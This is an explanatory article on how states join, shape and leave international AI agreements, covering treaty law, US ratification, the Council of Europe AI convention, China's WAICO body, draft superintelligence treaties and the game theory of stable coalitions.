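# How states join, shape and leave international AI agreements

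## Why no state can be made to join

International AI agreements are arrangements between states about how they will develop, use or restrict artificial intelligence. Some are legally binding treaties, some are non-binding political declarations, and some set up an international body. Proposals range from exchanging safety information to a worldwide halt on training frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Only a few companies and states can build these models, and such an agreement depends most on the participation of those states, above all the United States and China.

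All of these arrangements are limited by the lack of a world parliament that can pass a law over a state's objection. A state takes on treaty obligations by accepting them, and most treaties let it leave. States that have accepted an agreement are its members (treaty lawyers call them "parties"), and the rest are outsiders.

### Sovereignty and equality

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over its own territory and people. No foreign government or court has authority over a state unless that state has agreed to it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and each member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter gives the organisation no general power to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Which AI models a company may train in a data centre on a state's territory seems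 to be such a matter, at least until the state makes a treaty about it.

States are equal only in law. Kingsbury argues in *Sovereignty and Inequality* that the concept of sovereignty has allowed international lawyers to neglect inequality between societies. That inequality is very wide in AI. Tuvalu and China have the same right to refuse a cap on AI training, but Tuvalu's refusal would have almost no effect on the other states, while China's could defeat the purpose of the cap.

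### How a state becomes a member

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the steps for making treaties, and a state can stop at any of them.

The process starts with negotiation. At an international conference, adopting the final text takes a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A majority can therefore outvote a minority on the wording, but adoption does not yet bind any state, even one that voted for the text.

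The next step is signature, which is enough to bind a state to some treaties. States commonly sign subject to ratification, however, and a state that does so must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed to complete a very large training run would arguably breach this duty. It could end the duty before the run by announcing that it would not join.

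A state usually expresses its consent to be bound by a treaty through ratification, the formal act by which it accepts the treaty's obligations towards other states. To ratify, the government deposits a document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same effect in one step. When ratifying or acceding, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An exemption for military training runs would probably be incompatible with the object and purpose of a treaty meant to halt dangerous training altogether.

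Even then, the obligations may not have begun. A treaty enters into force on the terms its drafters set or, if they set none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Under that default, a single state could keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone, so drafters have good reason to set their own terms. The wait can be long either way, as with the Vienna Convention, which opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

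### What a treaty does to members and outsiders

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires its members to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Article 27 bars them from citing their own domestic law to excuse a breach. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-member state without that state's consent.

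Under the Convention, a state outside a treaty takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing, but it is presumed to accept a right that the members want to give it unless it indicates otherwise. The members of an AI agreement could therefore give outsiders access to their safety research without written acceptance, but would need it to impose a training cap on them. Article 34 protects outsiders from legal duties but not from every consequence of staying out. Members can still agree among themselves not to sell advanced chips to a state that doesn't join.

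Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary international law. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report for the US Congress, describes custom as the general and consistent practice of states, followed out of a sense of legal obligation. For example, the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as a statement of custom on many matters. This is disputed, and a witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that, in the Senate's opinion, the Convention departs from custom in important respects. States have no general practice of capping AI training, so there is no basis for a customary rule requiring them to do so.

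### The second gate at home

A government that wants to join may still need permission at home. The United States is the most important example for AI. American constitutional law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law, where it means any binding agreement between states. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains that in American constitutional law the term covers only agreements that the President has ratified after two-thirds of the Senate consented. The Senate does not ratify treaties itself, but it can refuse consent. If all 100 senators vote, 34 are enough to block a treaty that the President has negotiated and signed.

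The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the President may not ratify without accepting them. Presidents generally do not consult the Senate during negotiations, so it tends to set these conditions after the other governments have settled the text. George Washington tried consulting the Senate in person in August 1789 and, according to observers, left so frustrated that he vowed never to do it again.

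Most American commitments are made without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Mulligan distinguishes treaties in the narrow sense, which require that vote, from executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without it. For some executive agreements, the President obtains Congress's approval through ordinary legislation, which takes simple majorities in both houses, and for others the President relies on different legal authority.

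The executive route makes it easier for the United States to join an AI agreement, but it may not be enough to carry one out. Many provisions of treaties and executive agreements are not "self-executing", meaning that American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a cap on training would probably need such a law, with penalties, before it could restrain them. If Congress declined to pass it, the United States would still be bound by its obligation to the other members.

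### Treaties and declarations

Governments can also avoid legal obligation altogether. A text is a treaty if the states have put it in writing and intend international law to govern it. Its title is irrelevant, so a "memorandum" can be a treaty and a solemn "charter" can be a political declaration with no legal force.

Governments favor declarations partly because they don't have to be ratified or, in the United States, sent to the Senate. Signatories can also make the text as vague or as short-lived as they like. A government that breaks a declaration has broken no law, though its reputation may suffer. Mulligan notes that such instruments may still carry significant moral and political incentives for compliance.

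A declaration can also be a first step between governments that do not trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a binding treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their illustrative path to the treaty begins with a joint declaration on responsible AI by the American and Chinese heads of state. Confidential disclosures follow, then negotiations and trials of verification methods. The formal agreement comes only in the fourth of six stages.

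Speed also matters. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a treaty took as long to enter into force as the Vienna Convention did, that computation would fall by a factor of more than 59,000 in the meantime, and a cap on training computation written at the start would by then permit very different systems. A declaration can take effect the day leaders announce it, but it requires little of its signatories, so a long list of them is poor evidence of how many states would accept a binding limit.

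### Does a treaty take sovereignty away?

People who oppose a treaty often object that it would surrender national sovereignty. The best-known judicial answer to that objection came in a case about a steamship, the *Wimbledon*. In March 1921 the director of Germany's Kiel Canal refused to let the ship through with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia were at war, and Germany's neutrality orders prohibited such cargoes. But Germany had accepted the Treaty of Versailles, which required it to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* lost eleven days waiting and two more sailing round Denmark. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to the new international court at The Hague.

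A state that binds itself by treaty is using its sovereign authority, much as a person who signs a contract is using the freedom to make contracts. The Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned this way in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). One of the arguments for Germany was that granting the wide right of passage at issue would mean abandoning an essential part of its sovereignty, which it "neither could nor intended to renounce by anticipation". The Court accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but declined to call this an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

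The judgment did not dispose of the German view entirely. The judges conceded that where a clause limiting sovereignty is in doubt, there is reason to read it narrowly, though never against its plain terms. Schucking (1923), the German judge, dissented and pressed the point further: a right of this kind over a foreign state's territory should limit that state's sovereignty as little as possible. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* (1998) treats the ruling as a way of getting round the tension between sovereignty and binding law, and adds that Germany itself had first made the argument the Court turned against it. The case is also an odd showpiece for free consent, since Germany had accepted the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power. (Under the Vienna Convention, unlawful force used to obtain a treaty is now a ground of invalidity.)

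The second reading seems better for an AI agreement, if only because under the first, accepting a limit would be a loss of sovereignty that no state could validly agree to, and so no arms treaty would bind anyone. Under either reading, outsiders cannot be forced to join. The readings differ over unclear clauses, where a member inclined to the German view would resolve every doubt in its own favour, such as whether a new technique counts as "training". Scher and colleagues say they wrote their limits as numbers for a related reason, to avoid disputes over what qualitative language means.

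### The Security Council exception

It is harder to say what a state has consented to when it has joined an institution that keeps making decisions. In *Sovereignty-Modern*, Jackson (2003) raises the problem of treaty bodies whose practice evolves and that then purport to bind their members. The strongest case is the UN Security Council, which is the main exception to the claim that states take on only the obligations they choose.

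States that join the United Nations agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, it can order measures such as interrupting trade and communications, and if those are inadequate, it can authorise military force. The Charter's protection for domestic matters does not apply to these enforcement measures. On paper, then, the Council could determine that one country's attempt to build superintelligence threatens the peace, and order every UN member to stop selling that country chips. The target's objection would not matter, because it consented in advance, and in general terms, when it accepted the Charter.

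Something close to this has happened with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and then tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718, although North Korea was no longer a member of the treaty. The sanctions did not stop the programme or make North Korea a member again. The Council can impose duties and penalties on a state but cannot ratify a treaty on its behalf, so even this exception is not, strictly speaking, forced membership.

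The Security Council cannot force the leading AI states to join. It has fifteen members, and any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. The United States or China could therefore veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state. The Council can only compel states that have no veto and no permanent member protecting them. If the United States and China agreed to halt AI development, the Council might be quite useful to them against third countries, but it cannot bring about their own agreement.

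### Two draft agreements

An agreement that covers the leading AI states therefore has to be acceptable to them, and two recent drafts try to achieve this in very different ways.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. Members of the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's arithmetic steps) and monitor those above 10^22. They would act under an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other states could join. Those that didn't would have no access to AI chips and could face sabotage or military attack if they tried to build superintelligence.

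Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The project would build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight allied founding members would share 15%. China could join later by buying a stake. Non-members would receive part of the profits and access to some of the project's models if they did not train frontier models, but would lose all AI-related trade if they did.

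## Who may join existing AI bodies, and who has

Both drafts are proposals without members. Governments' existing arrangements on AI are much milder, and none caps frontier AI training. They differ a good deal in whom they admit, and a body's admission rule tends to vary with what it asks of its members.

### Admission as a design choice

The founders of an international body write its admission rule, and states that join later must accept it. The most open rule admits any state that wants to join. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has nearly every state in the world as a member, so its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics can to some extent be treated as their shared position. Under an open rule, a government that stays out also cannot claim that others excluded it. But the members disagree about a great deal, so a text that all of them can accept usually requires little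 of them.

Other bodies admit only states from their own region. The African Union has a continental AI strategy, and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, has a guide to AI governance. States in the same region often trade heavily with each other and already share a secretariat, which makes it easy to add AI to the agenda. But geography is an odd criterion for frontier AI, because the United States and China are in different regions and people can use a model thousands of miles from the data centre where a company trained it.

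Founders can also require members to share certain values. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, is defined by human rights and its members' democratic values. Governments with similar courts and politics probably find it easier to trust one another with sensitive information, and they can write more specific rules because they already agree on more. But requiring democratic values excludes China, so a body with that requirement cannot be where the leading AI states limit each other.

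### Fifteen instruments compared

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen international AI instruments by rules of this kind. They focused mainly on WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025 and which was still only a plan when they wrote their draft in June 2026. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. These affiliations are relevant because China hosts the organisation and Brazil has since signed its founding agreement. The authors declare no competing interests and have published their data.

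For each instrument they recorded the condition of entry as "values-gated", "capability-gated", "regional" or "universal-open". (Their table also uses a fifth label, "club", for two summit declarations and for a statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.) They then rated how strongly each text emphasises certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of those ratings into an index:

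orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. A breadth score runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. A formalization score, out of five, counts how much machinery exists: a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, rules for voting and a clear list of members. Ten of the fifteen came out like this:

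| Instrument | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | universal-open | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | universal-open | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | universal-open | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | universal-open | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| BRICS statement | club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
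| African Union strategy | regional | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
| OECD principles | capability-gated | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | values-gated | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | values-gated | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be unlike any established body in combining membership open to every state, no test of values or regime type, and an agenda built around development. In their analysis, only China's own 2023 initiative shares these features, and it is a declaration without an organisation. They also find that none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments puts development at the centre of its work.

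How empty the corner is depends on how the index is calculated. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1. Guey and colleagues describe it as near the centre, but by their numbers it is open to everyone and leans the same way as WAICO, half as far. A slightly different boundary would put it inside the corner.

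They acknowledge other limits. The fifteen instruments are a small part of a field with more than a hundred bodies, and they selected these so that each of four blocs would be represented, which makes it less surprising that blocs appear on the map. They chose the two axes on theoretical grounds. No second team has checked whether it would assign the same scores, and they had only stated intentions to read for WAICO. They also answer one likely objection, that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already combines universal membership with work on the digital divide. They reply that it is a technical agency, not a general AI body. That seems right, though it makes the claim narrow.

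The better-supported finding is that a body's entry rules are associated with the content of its texts. In this sample, the bodies that screen members by values are also the ones that emphasise rights and safety, and the texts that focus most on development come from China and groupings of developing countries.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the main binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council's member states, the European Union and the non-member states that had helped to draft the text could sign.

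All other states need an invitation to join. The organisation's Committee of Ministers can issue one only after the convention has entered into force, and only with the unanimous consent of the states already in it. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values", and each party can veto a state that it thinks does not share them. China took no part in the drafting, so it would need every party's consent to join.

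Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, gives dates for many of the signatures. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova and the European Union signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, Liechtenstein later that month, Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025 and Armenia in January 2026. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, but the register showed no ratification by any of those ten states. The United States, under President Biden, also signed on the first day, as did the United Kingdom, Norway and San Marino. Switzerland, Montenegro and Ukraine signed in 2025, bringing the total to at least eighteen signatories.

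Five signatories must ratify the convention before it enters into force, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union counts towards the five but not the three. Once three months have passed after the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the next month. In mid-2026, more than twenty months after the ceremony in Vilnius, the register had no date of entry into force for the Union, the only signatory that had ratified the convention, so it was not yet bound.

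A state that joins must mainly set up a system of domestic law, rather than achieve particular results. It must adopt or maintain "appropriate" measures so that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, require risk assessments, set up independent oversight and consider whether to ban some uses. Within two years, it must report to the other members on what it has done. For the rest of the private sector, it can either apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change this choice later by filing a new declaration.

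The exemptions matter most for frontier AI. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could probably train the world's most capable model without the convention applying to the training run.

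The text is fairly strict in other respects. The only reservation it allows is one that lets federal states respect the powers of their provinces, which would suit the United States. Amendments need every member's acceptance. But a member can leave at any time with a little over three months' notice.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Far more governments attended the AI conference that opened the next day. Shanghai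 Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations there.

Eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was speaking of 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua. (The sum comes to 37. Either one more state signed in the autumn or the original 29 did not include China.)

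A "founding member" of WAICO may not yet be a member in the legal sense, which usually requires ratification as well as signature. The Chinese ministry gives the title to states that have signed. Serbia's government claimed it even earlier. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) dates the status from a cabinet decision of 25 June on opening talks, three weeks before any state signed.

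China was the first to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) records the vote on 6 November in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) approves the agreement in one sentence, without conditions. The vote came less than four months after the signing, a speed that a US president seeking the Senate's consent to a treaty could hardly count on.

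Public accounts of the agreement are vague about its rules. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, says the agreement covers decision procedures and membership, but does not explain how members will vote, who can reject an applicant or how a member can leave. The report mentions "sovereign equality", which would be consistent with one vote per state but does not establish that rule. China's foreign ministry says that more countries are welcome, and none of the official descriptions mentions a values test for membership.

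Members' obligations are just as vague. CCTV News describes three areas of work: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries' technology and industry with one another's needs, and supporting the United Nations' role in AI governance. These are mostly services the organisation would provide. The broadcaster reports that joining will not affect a state's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the objectives, which is not the same as making it a duty for members.

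Guey and colleagues made three predictions before the signing, which can be roughly checked against the list of signatories. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, which is what happened. They expected no political condition on entry, and none has appeared. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and Brazil and Serbia belong to both. More strikingly, Georgia signed both the Council of Europe's convention and China's agreement. A government can comfortably do that as long as neither text requires anything the other forbids.

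### The United Nations and the declarations

In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue without ratifying anything. The panel consists of experts who assess evidence. Neither body can order a government to change its policy, and states that take part have few obligations to one another beyond those of UN membership.

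In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a way of managing the risks of AI that includes every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He has no power to bind them to this, and a year is short. China took almost four months to ratify an agreement that it wrote itself and that requires little of it, and the Council of Europe's convention went far longer without entering into force. Governments could finish a political framework in time, but a binding treaty with real limits would need unusual speed.

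Two months earlier, 21 countries had called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) names the Netherlands among them and notes that the United States and China were missing. The 21 countries are asking for obligations that do not exist yet and have not taken any on, and the two states whose conduct they most want to affect did not join the call.

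The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, unusually allowed companies to sign alongside governments. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, had signed, as had ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Companies normally cannot sign treaties between states, so a declaration can include some American developers whose government has declined to take part, although their compliance is voluntary.

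### Breadth and depth

An agreement's depth is how far it makes its members do things they would not have done anyway, and its breadth is how many states join. One would expect deeper agreements to have fewer members, since each added duty gives some government a reason to stay away. Guey and colleagues describe a similar choice, in which some founders accept a smaller membership to build a like-minded community, while others build the widest coalition they can, "accepting normative thinness as the price of breadth".

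China's agreement, which promised its signatories that it would hardly constrain them, drew about 38 signatures in less than four months. The Council of Europe's convention, which requires laws, remedies and reports, drew roughly half as many over a much longer period, and ratifications have come more slowly still. The difference may partly reflect how much each agreement requires of its members, but two treaties are too few to show how much, and they differ in other ways. Most countries need an invitation to join the Council of Europe's convention, which partly explains its short list of signatories. China put diplomatic effort into its organisation and offers training and aid to those who join.

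A narrow membership does not guarantee a deep agreement either. The Council of Europe's drafters were a fairly like-minded group and still left out defence, national security and most research. The six governments behind the Paris Call, an even smaller group, produced a text with no legal force. On the training of frontier AI, existing agreements are shallow whether their membership is broad or narrow. The one deep text is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which has no members.

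Counting states may also be the wrong way to measure breadth. If only a few states can build frontier AI, a cap accepted by two of them could do more than a declaration signed by a hundred states. By that measure, a joint promise by the United States and China would have had more breadth than the request for oversight that 21 countries made in September 2026. The number of states matters more for other purposes, such as limiting where a developer could move its data centres, or making a rule look legitimate to states that didn't help write it.

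### The American and Chinese positions

Both governments appeal to sovereignty but draw different conclusions from it. American policy has changed with the presidency. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024. A year later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. Kratsios treats sovereignty as a reason not to build the institution.

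The Chinese government treats respect for sovereignty as a condition for any global institution. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, alongside development, fairness, open cooperation, and safety and controllability. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted by 曹 and 孙, said in November 2026 that China wanted a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. A text from the heads of state of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, likewise puts cooperation on AI "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty"; it is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

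These positions are closer in practice than they sound. China supports global governance and has ratified a treaty, but its state broadcaster describes that treaty as leaving national AI development largely alone. Neither government has accepted an outside limit on the models its companies may train. The Chinese wording leaves slightly more room for limits, because a promise to avoid "unnecessary" constraints implies that some could be necessary, though Beijing has not said which.

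### Would a safety treaty weaken the leading state?

Two writers outside government, McBride and Thierer (2025), make a fuller argument for American reluctance. McBride lectures at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Thierer is a fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, they contend that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They argue that the United States leads in AI and gains security and wealth from its lead, and that if it accepted limits, other states would use the time to catch up or overtake it.

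The argument holds only if those other states are not held back in the same way. McBride and Thierer expect illiberal governments either to refuse to join, as China refused to endorse even a non-binding blueprint on military AI, or to join and cheat once their security is at stake, which other members would struggle to detect. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the goal was clear and the components were scarce, costly or bulky. To check an AI system, they would need deep access to models, data and code, which no government or company is likely to grant. McBride and Thierer also argue that people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means even within one country, and that foreign governments might press the United States to give up some of its constitutional protection of speech.

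This is a strong case against a one-sided limit, but a much weaker one against the treaties actually under discussion. The Council of Europe's convention would bind the United States and not China, but it exempts the defence and security work that McBride and Thierer most want to protect. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would set the same cap for both countries and give each a veto. It also avoids the quarrel over the word "safe", because it limits the amount of computation. Foreign pressure cannot bind the United States to this treaty without US consent.

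Defenders of treaties have to concede that an equal cap can burden the leader more than the follower. If the cap is below what the leader can already do, the follower can advance until it reaches the cap while the leader stands still. Whether the leader should accept that loss depends on how dangerous further progress would be, which defenders and critics of treaties disagree about. McBride and Thierer, writing in January 2025 about much weaker models than those of late 2026, think that fears of AI-enabled weapons and of catastrophe are overblown. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, and for anyone who agrees, a lead in the race to build it is not worth protecting.

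The objection about verification is harder to answer. Frontier training currently takes large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors can count without reading anyone's code, so the comparison with nuclear materials is better than McBride and Thierer allow. However, they expect the cost of training to fall quickly, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that supports them, which shows the computation needed for training falling. If that trend continued, a cheater would have fewer chips to hide each year. China's quick ratification of the WAICO agreement does not settle whether it would cheat, because that agreement constrains its members so little that they have little reason to.

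## When joining pays: the economics of treaty participation

McBride and Thierer expected some governments to join an AI treaty and cheat, and others to stay out altogether. Staying out is lawful and can be the most advantageous choice. If other states stop training dangerous models, a state that never joined is also safer, and it can keep training its own. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from an agreement without joining it or bearing its burdens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, applies the idea to countries, which gain when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would each rather keep their own lead.

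Most of the theory comes from environmental economics, where the same problem arises with fish stocks and air pollution. The economist Scott Barrett developed much of it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

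### The two stability conditions

Barrett treats a treaty as a three-step game. Each state first decides independently whether to join. The members then decide together how much to contribute, based on what is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself.

Write M(k) for what one member gets when the treaty has k members, and O(k) for what one outsider gets. A treaty with k members is stable if it meets two conditions:

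- Internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1). A member does at least as well by staying as it would by leaving, given that its departure would reduce the membership by one.
- External stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1). An outsider does at least as well by staying out as it would by becoming the next member.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to 1983 work on price-fixing cartels. A cartel has much the same weakness as a treaty, since a firm outside it can sell at the high price without cutting its own output.

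### Twenty states: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty identical states can each make one contribution to a common good, for instance by giving up a dangerous kind of training run. Each contribution is worth 1 to every state, including the one that makes it, and costs that state 3.5.

No state will contribute alone, because it would give up 3.5 to gain 1. Yet if all twenty contributed, each would get 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each state does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed.

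A treaty helps a little. Three members would each gain 3 at a cost of 3.5, so together they would choose to contribute nothing. Four members would each gain 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 after costs, so they would contribute. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) gives the general rule that, in games of this kind, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here the ratio is 3.5, so the stable number is four.

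The coalition of four meets both conditions. If one member left, the other three would stop contributing, and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0. An outsider gets 4 without contributing and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. A coalition of five would not last, because any member could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5 while the other four kept contributing.

All twenty states together gain 66 from this treaty, out of a possible 330. The four members do all the work, but each gains less than any of the sixteen states outside the treaty.

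### Why treaties achieve least where they could gain most

In the example, as in Barrett's more general findings, more states join when there is less to gain from full cooperation. If a contribution costs 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 370 in total, but the stable treaty has two members and secures a tenth of that. If a contribution costs 18.5, nineteen of the twenty states join and secure 95% of the possible gain, but the possible gain is only 30.

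Treaty members can punish a state that leaves only by ceasing to contribute themselves, and they will do so only when contributing no longer benefits them. When the benefits of contributing far outweigh the burden, a few states will continue regardless, so the rest can safely leave. Barrett describes this as a credibility problem in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Where cooperation would bring the largest gains, only severe penalties deter free-riding, but these often hurt the states that impose them too much to be believable.

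Stable treaties also tend to be small in richer models. *The economics of international agreements*, Barrett's report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example in which ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut. The stable treaty has three members, who earn 4,600 each, while outsiders earn 6,200 each. The treaty raises the ten countries' combined earnings from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise them to 200,000. Under other formulas for costs and benefits, the size of a stable treaty can range from no members to every country. But when many countries share the problem, large treaties appear only where cooperation adds very little.

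Repeated dealings may not be enough to sustain full cooperation among states. In theory, patient states can sustain it by threatening to stop cooperating for good if anyone defects. Barrett argues that the injured states would not carry out this threat, because doing so would hurt them too and they would rather renegotiate and resume cooperating. The number of states that can sustain full cooperation when renegotiation is possible depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that for some problems even three countries cannot sustain it, while for others 200 can.

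Later economists have looked for ways to enlarge the coalition. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reviews several, and the simplest is to set more modest targets, which attract more members. Barrett points out that every state then joins but continues to free-ride by doing too little.

Another option is to charge states for leaving, which Grabisch and colleagues found can make larger coalitions stable. In the twenty-state example, a member of any coalition bigger than four gains 2.5 by leaving, so a charge above 2.5 would keep it in. The charge would not bring anyone in, though, because a fifth or later member still loses 2.5 by joining.

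### Adding a penalty for outsiders

Now suppose the members penalise outsiders, perhaps by refusing to sell them something they need, so that each outsider loses 0.2 for every member. When k other states are contributing members, a state that joins gets k + 1 − 3.5, or k − 2.5. A state that stays out gets k − 0.2k, or 0.8k. Joining is therefore better when at least 13 other states are contributing members.

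| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 10.5 | 13 | 10.4 |
| 19 | 16.5 | 19 | 15.2 |

A state therefore gains by joining once thirteen others are in. If all twenty join, none wants to leave, because leaving would cut its payoff from 16.5 to 15.2. But the coalition of four is also still stable. The states outside it now get 3.2 instead of 4, which is more than the 1.5 they would get by joining.

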